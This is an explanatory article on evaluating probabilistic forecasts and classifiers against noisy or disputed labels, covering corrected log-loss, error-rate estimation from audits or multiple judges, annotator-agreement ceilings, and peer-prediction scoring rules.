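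No single factor can work, because the same label errors reduce different forecasters' scores by different proportions. A specialist who knows the answer to 30% of the statements for certain and has no idea about the rest provides 0.300 bits about the truth, more than the 80% forecaster's 0.278. But each certain answer provides only 0.531 bits about the clerk's label, so the specialist's measured information is 0.3 × 0.531 = 0.159 bits, less than the 80% forecaster's 0.173. The clerk's errors reverse the ranking even though they are completely random.

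Such a reversal can't happen if one forecast is a garbled version of the other, because the data-processing inequality then applies to both the truth and the label. In other cases, the ratio roughly indicates how much of the attainable score a forecaster has reached. Correcting properly for the noise requires the error rates.

### The incentive to forecast the label

Label errors also change which probability a forecaster should report to get the best score. Suppose a forecaster is right 80% of the time but agrees with the clerk's labels 74% of the time. Reporting 80% gives an expected log-loss of 0.74 × 0.322 + 0.26 × 2.322 = 0.842 bits against those labels, and reporting 74% lowers it to 0.827. Against the truth, reporting 80% gives the lower loss, 0.722 bits compared with 0.736.

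Log-loss is still a proper scoring rule when the label is noisy, but forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their probability that the *label* will be "true", rather than their probability that the statement is true. If the label is wrong with probability e whether the statement is true or false, and the forecaster believes the statement is true with probability p, the best report is e + (1 − 2e)p. With 10% errors, this stays between 10% and 90%.

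Ignoring this advice adds only 0.015 bits to the loss of the forecaster who says 80%, but the penalty grows quickly with confidence. A forecaster who is right 99% of the time and says 99% loses 0.730 bits per item, compared with 0.494 for a report adjusted to the labels. One who is right 99.9% of the time and says 99.9% loses 1.006 bits, more than the 1 bit lost by someone who knows nothing and always says 50%. A scorer who looked only at the log-loss would therefore reject the most accurate of these forecasters.

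Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, describes the general problem for weather forecasts. When observations are imperfect, proper scores favour good forecasts of the observation, so a forecaster who predicts the truth less well can score better. Changes in observation quality can also hide changes in forecast quality. If our forecaster improved from 80% to 82% while the clerk's error rate rose from 10% to 13%, agreement with the labels would fall slightly, from 74% to 73.7%.

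The same thing happens with measured quantities. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, work through a case from Ferro in which the truth follows a normal distribution and the instrument adds an independent normal error. The variances add, so the forecast with the best expected log-loss against the readings is wider than the correct forecast of the truth. If the standard deviation is 2 degrees for the true temperature and 1 degree for the thermometer's error, the best forecast has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24 degrees.

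Label noise matters most when people use scores to train or select forecasters, because the scores will favour those who best imitate the labeller. A scorer can at least tell forecasters whether to predict the true answer or the recorded label. If they have to predict the true answer, the score also needs to correct for label errors.

### Scoring against an uncertain observation

Weijs and van de Giesen (2011), in *Accounting for Observational Uncertainty in Forecast Verification*, replace the single recorded answer with a set of probabilities. What they call an uncertain observation, o, gives the probability of each possible true answer after someone has read the instrument. They then define two scores for a forecast f:

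$$\text{divergence score} = D(o\,\|\,f) = \sum_t o(t)\log_2\frac{o(t)}{f(t)}$$

$$\text{cross-entropy score} = -\sum_t o(t)\log_2 f(t) = D(o\,\|\,f) + H(o)$$

The divergence score measures how far the forecast is from the observation. The cross-entropy score estimates how surprised someone who believed the forecast would be to learn the truth. The two scores differ by H(o), the uncertainty that remains after the observation, so their averages over many forecasts differ by the average of H(o). When the observation is certain, H(o) is zero and both scores equal ordinary log-loss.

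Suppose the forecast gives rain a probability of 80%, and the rain gauge leaves a 90% probability that it rained. The cross-entropy score is 0.522 bits. The gauge's uncertainty accounts for 0.469 bits, and the remaining 0.053 is the divergence score. Now replace the gauge with a worse one that leaves only an 80% probability of rain. The cross-entropy score rises to 0.722 bits, but the divergence score falls to zero, which is a perfect result. Weijs (2011), in *Information Theory for Risk-based Water System Operation*, points out that worse observations improve the divergence score, which is a drawback when comparing forecasts for two places with different instruments. The cross-entropy score is better for that purpose, though the divergence score has the philosophical advantage of not referring to any truth beyond the observations.

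The cross-entropy and divergence scores both divide into uncertainty, resolution and miscalibration, and the resolution and miscalibration terms are identical. The uncertainty term is the entropy of the average observation in the cross-entropy score, and that entropy minus the average observational uncertainty in the divergence score.

Weijs tried both scores on three years of forecasts from the Dutch meteorological institute, KNMI, of the probability that at least 0.3 mm of rain would fall in a day. He assumed a normally distributed error around each gauge reading, so a reading of 0.4 mm, for example, became a 93% probability that at least 0.3 mm had fallen. As he increased the assumed error, the divergence score improved and the cross-entropy score got worse. Under this error model, a scorer who ignored the gauge's uncertainty would overrate the forecasts.

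But most of the deterioration came from readings of exactly 0 mm. Many of these were from cloudless days, when it clearly had not rained, yet the error model gave rain a noticeable probability. When Weijs treated these readings as certain, the cross-entropy score hardly changed for errors of up to 0.3 mm. The conclusion about the forecasts therefore depended on an unrelated assumption about dry days.

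An even more important assumption for labels with many errors is that the forecast adds no evidence about the truth beyond the observation. The cross-entropy score takes its probabilities from the observation alone, so with the clerk's labels, each recorded answer gets a 90% probability of being right. The 80% forecaster's average cross-entropy score is then 0.938 bits, while the log-loss against the truth is 0.722. The recorded answer is in fact right 97% of the time when forecaster and clerk agree, but only 69% when they disagree. Using these probabilities gives exactly 0.722 bits, but the scorer must already know the forecaster's accuracy to calculate them. The problem is small for a good rain gauge, because the forecast adds little to the reading.

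Weijs and van de Giesen conclude that ignoring the noise can overstate or understate a forecaster's skill, depending on how the noise arises. If errors are made in recording the truth, independently of the forecast, the measured skill is too low. In the clerk's case, for example, a forecaster who is right 80% of the time matches 74% of the labels.

In the opposite case, the forecaster has learned to predict the record, and the truth differs from the record for unrelated reasons. For example, a program trained on one gauge's readings may match that gauge 80% of the time, but we want to know whether it rained in the district as a whole. If the district differs from the gauge on a random 10% of days, the program is right about the district only 74% of the time. The forecast is connected to the truth only through the label, so the data-processing inequality gives I(F;T) ≤ I(F;Y), and the measured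 skill is too high. The same may apply to a model trained on a single expert's verdicts. The direction of a score's bias therefore depends on how the forecaster learned.

### Estimating the ceiling from repeated labels

The ceiling depends on the label error rate, which nobody can observe directly when the truth is unavailable. Having two people label the same items gives an estimate. If each is right with probability a and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

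$$c = a^2 + (1-a)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{1+\sqrt{2c-1}}{2}.$$

When there are two possible answers and the judges are better than chance, a scorer can estimate the judges' accuracy from how often they agree. Two judges who are each right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, agree on 82% of the items. A scorer who sees 82% agreement can therefore infer an accuracy of 90% and, for evenly split answers, a ceiling of 0.531 bits on the score. Both estimates are too high if the judges share mistakes, because they then agree more often without being more accurate.

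Many researchers have treated the agreement rate as the limit on what a program can achieve. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), a study of programs that judge whether tweets are positive or negative, has as its main hypothesis that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. The formula shows why this is wrong under the simple error model. A predictor as accurate as one judge would match a judge on 82% of the items, and a predictor who is right 95% of the time would match on 86%. A perfect predictor would match on 90%, because only the judge can then be mistaken. In general, a predictor agrees with a judge more often than the judges agree with each other exactly when the predictor is more accurate than they are.

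*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) used a simulation to test the claim that agreement between annotators limits how well a model can perform. Two artificial annotators answered "yes" or "no" at random, with probabilities that depended on the item. A simple statistical model was trained on 1,000 of their labels and tested on 100 new items. Performance was measured by F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were correct with the share of "yes" items found. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' average against each other was 0.58. The model could score higher because it learned the general pattern behind the answers and always gave the more likely answer.

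The model kept its advantage in many variations, even when the annotators had different thresholds for saying "yes", but lost it when it lacked enough of the information the annotators used. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems scoring above the agreement rate. They suspect that the mistaken belief that this rate is a ceiling wastes money, and give the example of researchers who paid for a new test of word similarity, SimLex-999, in part because programs had reached the supposed ceiling on older tests.

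Collecting more labels raises the ceiling. If three independent judges are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. Using the majority label raises the ceiling from 0.531 to 0.816 bits and the 80% forecaster's measured information from 0.173 to 0.246 bits, fairly close to the true 0.278. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against such combined labels as a lower bound on accuracy against the truth. The bound holds for the clerk's random errors, but it would fail for a program that copies the mistakes most judges make.

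### When disagreement is not error

So far each item has had one true answer. When people disagree about whether a remark is ironic, there may be no single true answer, and each person's label may be correct. Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that machine learning usually treats such variation as noise to minimize, which assumes that a ground truth exists.

The alternative is to make the distribution of opinions the target. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of 100 people, 62 might say that it follows, 25 that it does neither and 13 that it contradicts. A model that reports these shares has an expected log-loss of 1.31 bits on a randomly chosen person's answer,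 the lowest possible for a model that sees only the sentences. A model that reports 90%, 5% and 5% has an expected log-loss of 1.74 bits. The difference of 0.43 bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's.

This is the divergence score again. It is a natural choice here because there is no truth beyond the opinions for the cross-entropy score to estimate. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) uses the same divergence as its main diagnostic.

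Scoring models against only the majority answer, instead of the full distribution of human answers, can reverse which one looks better. If the majority answer is "follows", a model that assigns that answer a 62% probability looks underconfident. Kohli trained one version of a language model on majority labels and another on the full distributions from 100 annotators. The version trained on distributions had a 40% lower divergence from human opinion on new items, but its calibration error against the majority answers was 0.098, compared with 0.036 for the other version. Their accuracy was almost the same, 77.8% and 76.9%. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports both accuracy against the majority and distance from the human distribution.

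Good distributions need more labels, and how many depends on the purpose. When Kohli built the training distributions from fewer people's labels, about 10 per item gave most of the improvement in divergence, but the model needed between 20 and 50 to learn which items people disagree about. These numbers come from a task with three possible answers and may not carry over to other tasks.

Some evaluations measure the distance from human opinion without a logarithm. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for models that predict disagreement. Its earlier editions used cross-entropy, but the organizers dropped it after research found that it behaves counterintuitively. Even a perfect prediction of an even split has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, though subtracting the entropy of the human distribution solves this. For irony, the competition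 now uses the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and observed shares. For answers on a numerical scale, it uses the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the answers are, so predicting 5 when people say 6 is penalized less than predicting 1.

The Manhattan distance has a serious weakness when there are few annotators, because it is not proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that 10% of people would call a reply ironic, and the scorer will ask five of them. If the forecaster says 10%, the expected difference from the observed share is 0.118. If the forecaster says 0%, it is 0.100, because most groups of five will contain nobody who sees irony. The competition's irony data have about five annotators per item, so a model could score better by predicting 0% for rare opinions. The squared difference and the logarithm do not have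 this problem.

In the competition's second task, models predict how each annotator will answer. A distribution of opinions doesn't show who gave which answer, and when annotators disagree consistently, knowing who is answering reduces the uncertainty about the label.

Most real data contain both mistakes and genuine disagreement, and the agreement rate does not distinguish between them. For example, suppose two collections of yes/no items each have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels. In the first, every item has a true answer and each judge makes independent mistakes on 10% of items. In the second, judges make no mistakes, but they all agree on only 64% of the items and split evenly on the other 36%. Two randomly chosen judges agree 82% of the time in both collections.

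The two collections have different ceilings, however. In the first, the best possible predictor matches a random judge 90% of the time and scores 0.531 bits. In the second, a predictor given the spread of opinion on every item matches a random judge only 82% of the time, because no one can guess a judge's label better than chance when opinion is evenly split. So the agreement rate does limit accuracy there. But this predictor scores higher, at 0.640 bits, because knowing which items divide people is informative.

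Even with three judges per item, the two collections produce exactly the same mix of unanimous and divided answers. They first differ with four judges, who are unanimous on 65.6% of items in the first collection and 68.5% in the second. Many data sets have only three to five labels per item, too few to separate the two explanations without further assumptions.

Asking annotators for reasons is another way to separate mistakes from real disagreement. Leonardelli and colleagues describe VariErr, a set of 500 natural language inference items for which four annotators gave labels and explanations. In a second round, the annotators judged whether each pair of label and explanation was valid. A label is probably a mistake if the annotator who gave it no longer judges it valid. If other annotators accept the explanation for a label they did not choose, the disagreement is more likely to be real.

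*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows how uncertain a ceiling can be when such evidence is missing. Its main data set, GoEmotions, has an average of 3.41 annotators per text. A classifier that sorted the texts into seven groups of emotions disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator 38.8% of the time. Inoshita's estimates of how much of that error was unavoidable because people disagree ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on how the calculation allowed for the small number of annotators and for careless labels. Inoshita treats the 103% as a sign that something is wrong with the estimate, since it would mean that the classifier had beaten the ceiling.

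Small groups of annotators cause much of the trouble because they often agree by chance. If opinion on a text divides 80 to 20, three annotators will be unanimous 52% of the time, and a simple count will then show no disagreement. Careless mistakes raise the estimate of disagreement because they look like real differences of opinion. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the classifier's error was unavoidable.

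## Correcting the score for known label errors

A scorer who knows how often the labels are wrong can replace the usual loss for each recorded answer with a corrected one, chosen so that the effects of labelling errors on the average score cancel out over many items. The forecaster's best report is then again their real probability for the truth, so they no longer have an incentive to forecast the label.

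### The corrected loss

Let $e_1$ be the probability that the labeller records a true "yes" as "no", and $e_0$ the probability that the labeller records a true "no" as "yes". For a given forecast, let L(yes) and L(no) be the ordinary log-loss when the truth is "yes" or "no". We want two new losses, C(yes) and C(no), to use when the *label* is "yes" or "no". Whichever answer is true, their average over the labeller's possible mistakes should equal the ordinary loss:

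$$(1-e_1)\,C(\text{yes}) + e_1\,C(\text{no}) = L(\text{yes})$$
$$e_0\,C(\text{yes}) + (1-e_0)\,C(\text{no}) = L(\text{no})$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$C(\text{yes}) = \frac{(1-e_0)L(\text{yes}) - e_1 L(\text{no})}{1-e_0-e_1}, \qquad C(\text{no}) = \frac{(1-e_1)L(\text{no}) - e_0 L(\text{yes})}{1-e_0-e_1}.$$

The correction requires $e_0 + e_1 < 1$. If the error rates add up to 1, the labeller records "yes" equally often whether the truth is "yes" or "no", so the labels carry no information about the truth. If the rates add up to more than 1, the labels are worse than random, and the scorer should swap "yes" and "no" before correcting the score.

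Suppose a forecaster says 80% and is right 80% of the time, but a clerk flips 10% of the labels. The ordinary loss is 0.322 bits for a right answer and 2.322 for a wrong one. When the label agrees with the forecast, the corrected loss is (0.9 × 0.322 − 0.1 × 2.322) ÷ 0.8 = 0.072 bits. When it disagrees, the corrected loss is (0.9 × 2.322 − 0.1 × 0.322) ÷ 0.8 = 2.572 bits. The label agrees 74% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.74 × 0.072 + 0.26 × 2.572 = 0.722 bits, the same as the forecaster's average loss with perfect labels.

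The most accurate forecaster in the previous section is right 99.9% of the time and reports 99.9% confidence. The correction also lowers this forecaster's expected loss from 1.006 bits to 0.011.

Corrected losses can look strange on single items, and only their average is meaningful. This very confident forecaster gets a loss of −1.24 bits whenever the label agrees with the forecast and 11.21 bits whenever it disagrees. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% still need to be capped before scoring.

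### The cost in extra cases

The correction removes the bias but adds random variation. Dividing by $1-e_0-e_1$ widens the gap between the two possible losses, so chance has more effect on the average. If the label agrees with the forecast with probability m, the variance per item is

$$m(1-m)\left(\frac{L(\text{wrong})-L(\text{right})}{1-e_0-e_1}\right)^2.$$

For the 80% forecaster, with equal error rates for both answers, this gives:

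| Label error rate | Corrected loss if the label agrees | Corrected loss if it disagrees | Average | Standard deviation per item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.05 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.322 | 2.322 | 0.722 | 0.80 | 260 |
| 10% | 0.072 | 2.572 | 0.722 | 1.10 | 480 |
| 20% | −0.345 | 2.989 | 0.722 | 1.55 | 970 |
| 30% | −1.178 | 3.822 | 0.722 | 2.43 | 2,400 |
| 40% | −3.678 | 6.322 | 0.722 | 4.96 | 9,900 |
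| 45% | −8.678 | 11.322 | 0.722 | 9.98 | 40,000 |

At 10% the correction is cheap. As the error rate approaches one half, the number of items needed grows without limit.

### Error-corrected and surrogate scores

Ferro developed this kind of correction for weather forecasts, to solve the two problems described earlier: the incentive to forecast the observation and the dependence on observation quality. It solves both because the expected corrected score equals the score against the truth, whatever the error rates are. Ferro's method works for any set of categories. With more than two answers, the scorer solves a system of equations, one for each possible true answer.

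The method works for other proper scores too. With the clerk's labels, the 80% forecaster's corrected Brier score is −0.035 when the label agrees and 0.715 when it disagrees, and the average is the correct 0.160. For numerical forecasts, Ferro corrects the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only the forecast's mean and variance. A thermometer's random error raises the average squared difference between reading and forecast by the error's variance, so the correction subtracts that variance.

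Ferro illustrates the benefits with three data examples, including forecasts of tornadoes and aircraft icing. Both are checked against people's reports, and both also motivated *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment*. That paper takes the error rates from high-quality reference data or expert opinion.

Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, reach the same formula from research on training classifiers with noisy labels. They prove that the corrected score is strictly proper if the label's errors are independent of what the forecaster knows, given the truth. (Their formula for the variance has a stray factor of 2.)

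When that condition fails, the correction can make the score less accurate. Suppose the clerk still gets 10% of the labels wrong, but finds the same items difficult as the forecaster does, so 5% of the labels are wrong where the forecaster is right and 30% are wrong where the forecaster is wrong. The label now agrees with the forecast 82% of the time. The loss against the truth is still 0.722 bits, but the uncorrected loss is 0.682 and the corrected loss is 0.522.

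Something similar happens when a label records whether a measurement passed a threshold. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of extreme heat using two records of past temperatures, HRES-fc0 and ERA5. The records are most likely to disagree about days close to the threshold, which are also the days when good forecasts are uncertain. Wessel and colleagues therefore sorted the forecasts into ten bins by stated probability and estimated separate error rates for each bin, following *Uncertainties in the observational reference* (Ramon, Lledó and colleagues, 2024). The resulting score is still right on average but no longer proper, because a forecaster who changes the stated probability can also change which error rates apply.

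Before correction, the AI models beat the European weather centre's physics-based model when scored against HRES-fc0. Against ERA5, they were nearly equal at moderate thresholds, and the physics-based model scored higher at the highest ones. After correction, the AI models were ahead on both records. This is moderate evidence, since each record served as the "truth" for correcting the other and neither is error-free. Wessel and colleagues also treat the corrected score as unreliable wherever $1-e_0-e_1$ is below 0.05, which happens for the rarest events.

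### Averaging over the possible truths

Ferro's correction starts from the truth and averages over the labels it could produce. Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, go the other way. They start from the observation y and average the ordinary score over the truths that could have produced it:

$$B(y) = \sum_t p(t\,|\,y)\,L(t)$$

Bessac and Naveau's correction needs the overall distribution of the truth as well as the error rates. Suppose true temperatures have a mean of 15 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast is 15 degrees. If the thermometer reads 19, the raw squared error is 16. Ferro's correction subtracts the thermometer's error variance of 1, which leaves 15. Bessac and Naveau also account for the fact that a reading so far above the mean is probably too high.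 Their best estimate of the truth is 18.2 degrees with a variance of 0.8, so the expected squared error is 3.2² + 0.8 = 11.04.

Over many readings, both corrections average to the true value, 4, but Ferro's has 2.4 times the variance in this example. Naveau and Bessac prove that the variance of Ferro's correction is never smaller than the other's.

The proof that the averages agree applies only to a single forecast compared with many outcomes. For yes/no questions, Bessac and Naveau's score is the same as the cross-entropy score of Weijs and van de Giesen, so it also ignores the evidence that the forecast gives about the truth. Including that evidence would correct the average and cut the variance to 0.34, compared with 1.20 for the corrected loss, but the scorer would already have to know the forecaster's accuracy. Bessac and Naveau's method suits a good instrument and a well-known climate,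 while Ferro's is safer when the labels are poor and the forecaster is unknown.

### Finding the error rates with an audit

The most direct way to estimate the error rates is to pick some items at random and determine their true labels, however much work that takes. Checking only suspicious labels would make the error rates look too high.

Researchers who use language models as judges already do this. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* is about estimating what share of a model's answers are correct when another model does the marking. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) has people check a sample of the marks, and then applies a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

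$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{share marked correct} - e_0}{1-e_0-e_1}$$

If the judge marks 74% of the answers as correct and both error rates are 10%, the true share is (0.74 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 80%.

The two error rates need separate estimates, but a random audit may contain few items of one kind. If only 10% of the true answers are "yes", an audit of 100 items will include about ten, and an estimate of $e_1$ near 10% will have a standard error of over 9 percentage points. The same paper therefore proposes a way to divide the human checks to shorten the confidence interval.

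*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the audit can be reused for another model only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on that model's answers. A judge that is more lenient towards one model's style would violate this assumption. The paper also considers an alternative, PPI++, which uses audited answers from the model being evaluated.

The basic idea behind PPI++ also works for log-loss. The scorer computes the loss on each audited item against the truth and against the label, subtracts the second from the first, and adds the average difference to the average loss against the labels on all items. In the example where the clerk and the forecaster struggle with the same items, the loss against the labels is 0.682 bits and the average difference would be 0.040, which gives the correct 0.722. This method does not assume that the label's errors are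 unrelated to the forecast, but every forecaster needs an audit.

### Finding the error rates from several judges

When nobody can establish the truth even for a sample, a scorer can estimate the error rates from how often judges agree. The previous section's formula for two judges assumed they were equally accurate on both kinds of item. Liu and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary with three judges.

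Let p be the share of items whose true answer is "yes". If the judges have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently, the probabilities that one, two or three of them all say "yes" are

$$\alpha = p(1-e_1) + (1-p)e_0$$
$$\beta = p(1-e_1)^2 + (1-p)e_0^2$$
$$\gamma = p(1-e_1)^3 + (1-p)e_0^3.$$

The scorer can count how often one judge, a pair of judges and all three judges say "yes", and solve for the three unknowns. Suppose a single judge says "yes" on 31% of the items, a pair both say "yes" on 19.9%, and all three say "yes" on 15.43%. One solution is p = 30%, $e_1$ = 20% and $e_0$ = 10%. The other swaps "yes" and "no" in the true answers, so that 70% of them are "yes" and the judges are usually wrong. To choose between the two, the scorer must either know something more, such as whether most of the true answers are "yes", or assume that the judges are better than chance.

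Liu and colleagues prove that, if the assumptions hold, a fourth judge adds no information about the error rates. But a fourth judge can help test those assumptions, as in the earlier example of distinguishing random mistakes from genuine disagreement.

Their full method scores each forecaster against the report of another forecaster chosen at random. It first converts that report to a random "yes" or "no", so a forecast of 70% becomes "yes" 70% of the time. The error rates come only from the other forecasters' reports, so nobody can manipulate the correction to their own score. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) extends the method to more than two answers, where the scorer needs to know only the order of the answers from most to least common.

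They tested the method on 14 sets of human forecasts whose outcomes were known. Four sets came from the Good Judgment Project, which ran geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and three came from a competition organized by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The other seven came from MIT studies with questions on subjects such as state capitals and the prices of artworks. The majority answer was right on 58% to 96% of the questions, depending on the set.

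The method ranked forecasters fairly well without using the outcomes. For both the Brier score and log-loss, the correlation between the estimated and true scores was above 0.8 in 9 of the 14 sets. The best of four rival methods reached that level in at most 6. The estimated scores themselves were less accurate. On average, the estimated log-loss rose by only 0.79 for each 1-point rise in the true log-loss, so the method gave poor forecasters better scores than they deserved. Shared mistakes would have this effect, because a forecaster who is wrong along with everyone else appears to be right.

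Judges usually differ in ability, which calls for a latent-class model, one that treats the true answer as an unobserved category. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard version in 1979. It estimates separate error rates for each judge, starting from a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It calculates how often each judge departs from that guess, then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer for each item, giving more weight to the better judges. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

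Suppose three judges have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, and "yes" and "no" are equally common. The best judge says "yes" and the other two say "no". The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 if the true label is "yes" and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 if it is "no", so the probability of "yes" is 0.054 / 0.110, or 49%. A majority vote would record only "no". The model still assumes that judges make mistakes independently, so judges who copy each other will look more accurate than they are.

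### What a wrong error rate does

Suppose the clerk flips 10% of the labels but the scorer believes it is 20%. The scorer uses the corrected losses for 20%, which are −0.345 bits when the label agrees with the forecast and 2.989 bits when it disagrees. The label agrees 74% of the time, so the average is 0.74 × (−0.345) + 0.26 × 2.989 = 0.522 bits, well below the true 0.722. If the scorer assumes 5%, the average is 0.789 bits.

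Assuming the wrong error rate also distorts the forecaster's incentive. A scorer who assumes 20% in effect treats the forecaster's accuracy as (0.74 − 0.2) ÷ 0.6 = 90%, so the forecaster can lower the expected loss to 0.469 bits by claiming to be 90% sure. If the scorer assumes more than 26%, the implied accuracy is above 100%, an obvious sign that something is wrong. Without a cap on the stated probabilities, the forecaster could then lower the expected loss indefinitely by claiming more and more certainty.

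Adding unaudited items does not make the estimated error rates more accurate. If the two error rates are equal, an audit of 100 items estimates a 10% rate with a standard error of 3 percentage points. A scorer who gets 7% will report a loss of 0.764 bits, and one who gets 13% will report 0.673, even with a million forecasts. It is therefore sensible to repeat the calculation for a range of plausible error rates. Liu and colleagues' bound on the damage from misestimated rates grows with the inverse square of $1-e_0-e_1$, so the worst labels need the most careful audits.

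### Correcting mutual information

Mutual information needs a different correction from log-loss. Log-loss is an average of one loss per item, so correcting each loss corrects the average. But the terms in mutual information depend on the whole table of forecasts and answers, so the scorer has to recover the table for F and T before taking any logarithms.

For each forecast f, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the probability that the true answer is "yes":

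$$p(T=\text{yes}\,|\,f) = \frac{p(Y=\text{yes}\,|\,f) - e_0}{1-e_0-e_1}$$

After the 80% forecaster predicts "true", the clerk's label is "true" 74% of the time, so the recovered probability is 80%. The same calculation for "false" fills in the rest of the table, and the mutual information rises from the measured 0.173 bits back to 0.278. The correction also raises the score of the specialist who knows 30% of the answers for certain from 0.159 bits to 0.300, which correctly ranks the specialist above the forecaster again.

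In small samples the formula can produce impossible probabilities. If a forecaster says "no" to 50 items and three of the labels are "yes", the observed share is 6%, and with 10% errors the recovered probability is −5%. The scorer has to replace this with zero, which introduces some bias. Alternatively, the scorer can recalibrate the forecasts using the corrected log-loss and subtract the resulting loss from H(T). In a large sample, this understates the information if the recalibration is imperfect.

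*Finley Tornados*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, reproduces a well-known set of tornado forecasts that Finley made in 1884. Observers recorded a tornado on 28 of the 100 occasions when he predicted one, and on 23 of the 2,703 occasions when he predicted none. The mutual information between his forecasts and the records is 0.032 bits. Pocernich, in *Incorporating measurement error in skill assessment*, notes that people in Finley's day certainly did not see every tornado.

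If observers missed a fifth of the tornadoes regardless of the forecast, and never reported one that had not happened, the corrected table has 35 tornadoes after a forecast of "tornado" and about 29 after "no tornado", and the information rises to 0.041 bits. But observers might have watched the sky more carefully where Finley had predicted a tornado. If they saw all 28 tornadoes there and missed a fifth of those elsewhere, the information would be 0.030 bits, slightly less than the uncorrected figure.

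## Using another judge's answer in place of the truth

All of these corrections need error rates, which come from an audit or from a model of several judges. Without either, a scorer can still compare a judge's answers with peer reports, which are another judge's answers on the same items. Researchers call this peer prediction. It began as the problem of how to pay people for honest grades, reviews or image labels that nobody will check. A rule that pays careful judges more than careless ones can also serve as a score.

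### Why agreement is a bad reward

The simplest rule rewards two judges whenever they agree. Suppose half of a set of statements are true, and two judges who make independent mistakes are each right 80% of the time. They agree on 68% of the statements: both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. If they both said "yes" to everything, they would agree on 100% without reading the statements. Schoenebeck and Yu (2023) point out in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* that participants in an online experiment coordinated on the best-paid answers under an early peer-prediction rule.

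Rewarding agreement also discourages judges from reporting anything unusual. Suppose 10% of a set of proofs are flawed, and each judge is right on 80% of the flawed proofs and 80% of the sound ones. A judge who thinks a proof is flawed should expect an honest peer to say "flawed" only 38% of the time, because most proofs are sound. Saying "sound" instead gives a 62% chance of agreement. Over the whole set, an honest judge agrees with an honest peer on 68% of the proofs, while a judge who calls every proof sound agrees with that peer on 74%.

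Rewarding judges for mutual information removes both temptations. If a judge always gives the same answer, their answers have zero bits of mutual information with any other judge's, whereas the answers of two honest judges of the proofs have only 0.019 bits, which is still above zero.

### Paying for shared information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, turned this idea into a general rule. Each judge answers many items. The organiser picks a peer at random, counts how often each pair of answers occurs, and pays the judge MI(A;B), the information between the judge's reports A and the peer's reports B. This need not be Shannon's measure, but it must have two properties:

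- The data-processing inequality holds, so altering A without further information about B cannot raise MI(A;B).
- MI(A;B) is never negative, and it is zero when A and B are independent.

Suppose A is what a judge really thinks about each item. The judge cannot see the peer's answers, so any other report can depend only on A and chance. By the first property, that report cannot have a higher expected score than A. This holds whatever the peer does, even if the peer lies, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

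Kong and Schoenebeck also require the measure to be symmetric, so the peer's alterations cannot raise the score either. Judges who alter their answers separately therefore cannot score higher than if they all answered honestly.

The second property discourages laziness. A judge who doesn't read the statements gives answers that are independent of the peer's and earns nothing. If one of our 80% judges reads a random half of the statements and tosses a coin for the rest, the shared information falls from 0.096 bits to 0.024, a quarter of the full score. For the main measures that Kong and Schoenebeck use, doing a fraction of the work earns at most that fraction of the pay. A judge who weighs the pay against the effort will therefore read either everything or nothing.

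Judges can game the rule if they can use the items' order. If two judges agree to say "yes" to odd-numbered items and "no" to even-numbered ones, their answers would have a full bit of mutual information without either judge reading anything. The organiser therefore must show each judge the items in a separate random order, and the items must look alike before anyone reads them.

Mutual information doesn't penalise relabelling, so judges who all swap "yes" and "no" get the same score as honest ones. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no rule can prevent this kind of relabelling if the organiser knows nothing in advance about how the answers are distributed. They think the threat is minor, because swapping takes as much work as answering honestly and is riskier.

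The proof for this many-item rule assumes infinitely many answers, but in practice the organiser sees only a finite number.

### What two judges reveal about each other

These are the joint probabilities for the two independent judges who are each right 80% of the time:

| | B = "true" | B = "false" |
|---|---|---|
| **A = "true"** | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| **A = "false"** | 0.16 | 0.34 |

B agrees with A 68% of the time, so knowing A's answer leaves 0.904 bits of uncertainty about B's. The mutual information between their answers is therefore 1 − 0.904 = 0.096 bits, compared with 0.278 bits between each judge's answer and the truth. B's answer acts as a reference label with a 20% error rate, so A's score is the same as it was against a clerk who flips 20% of the labels.

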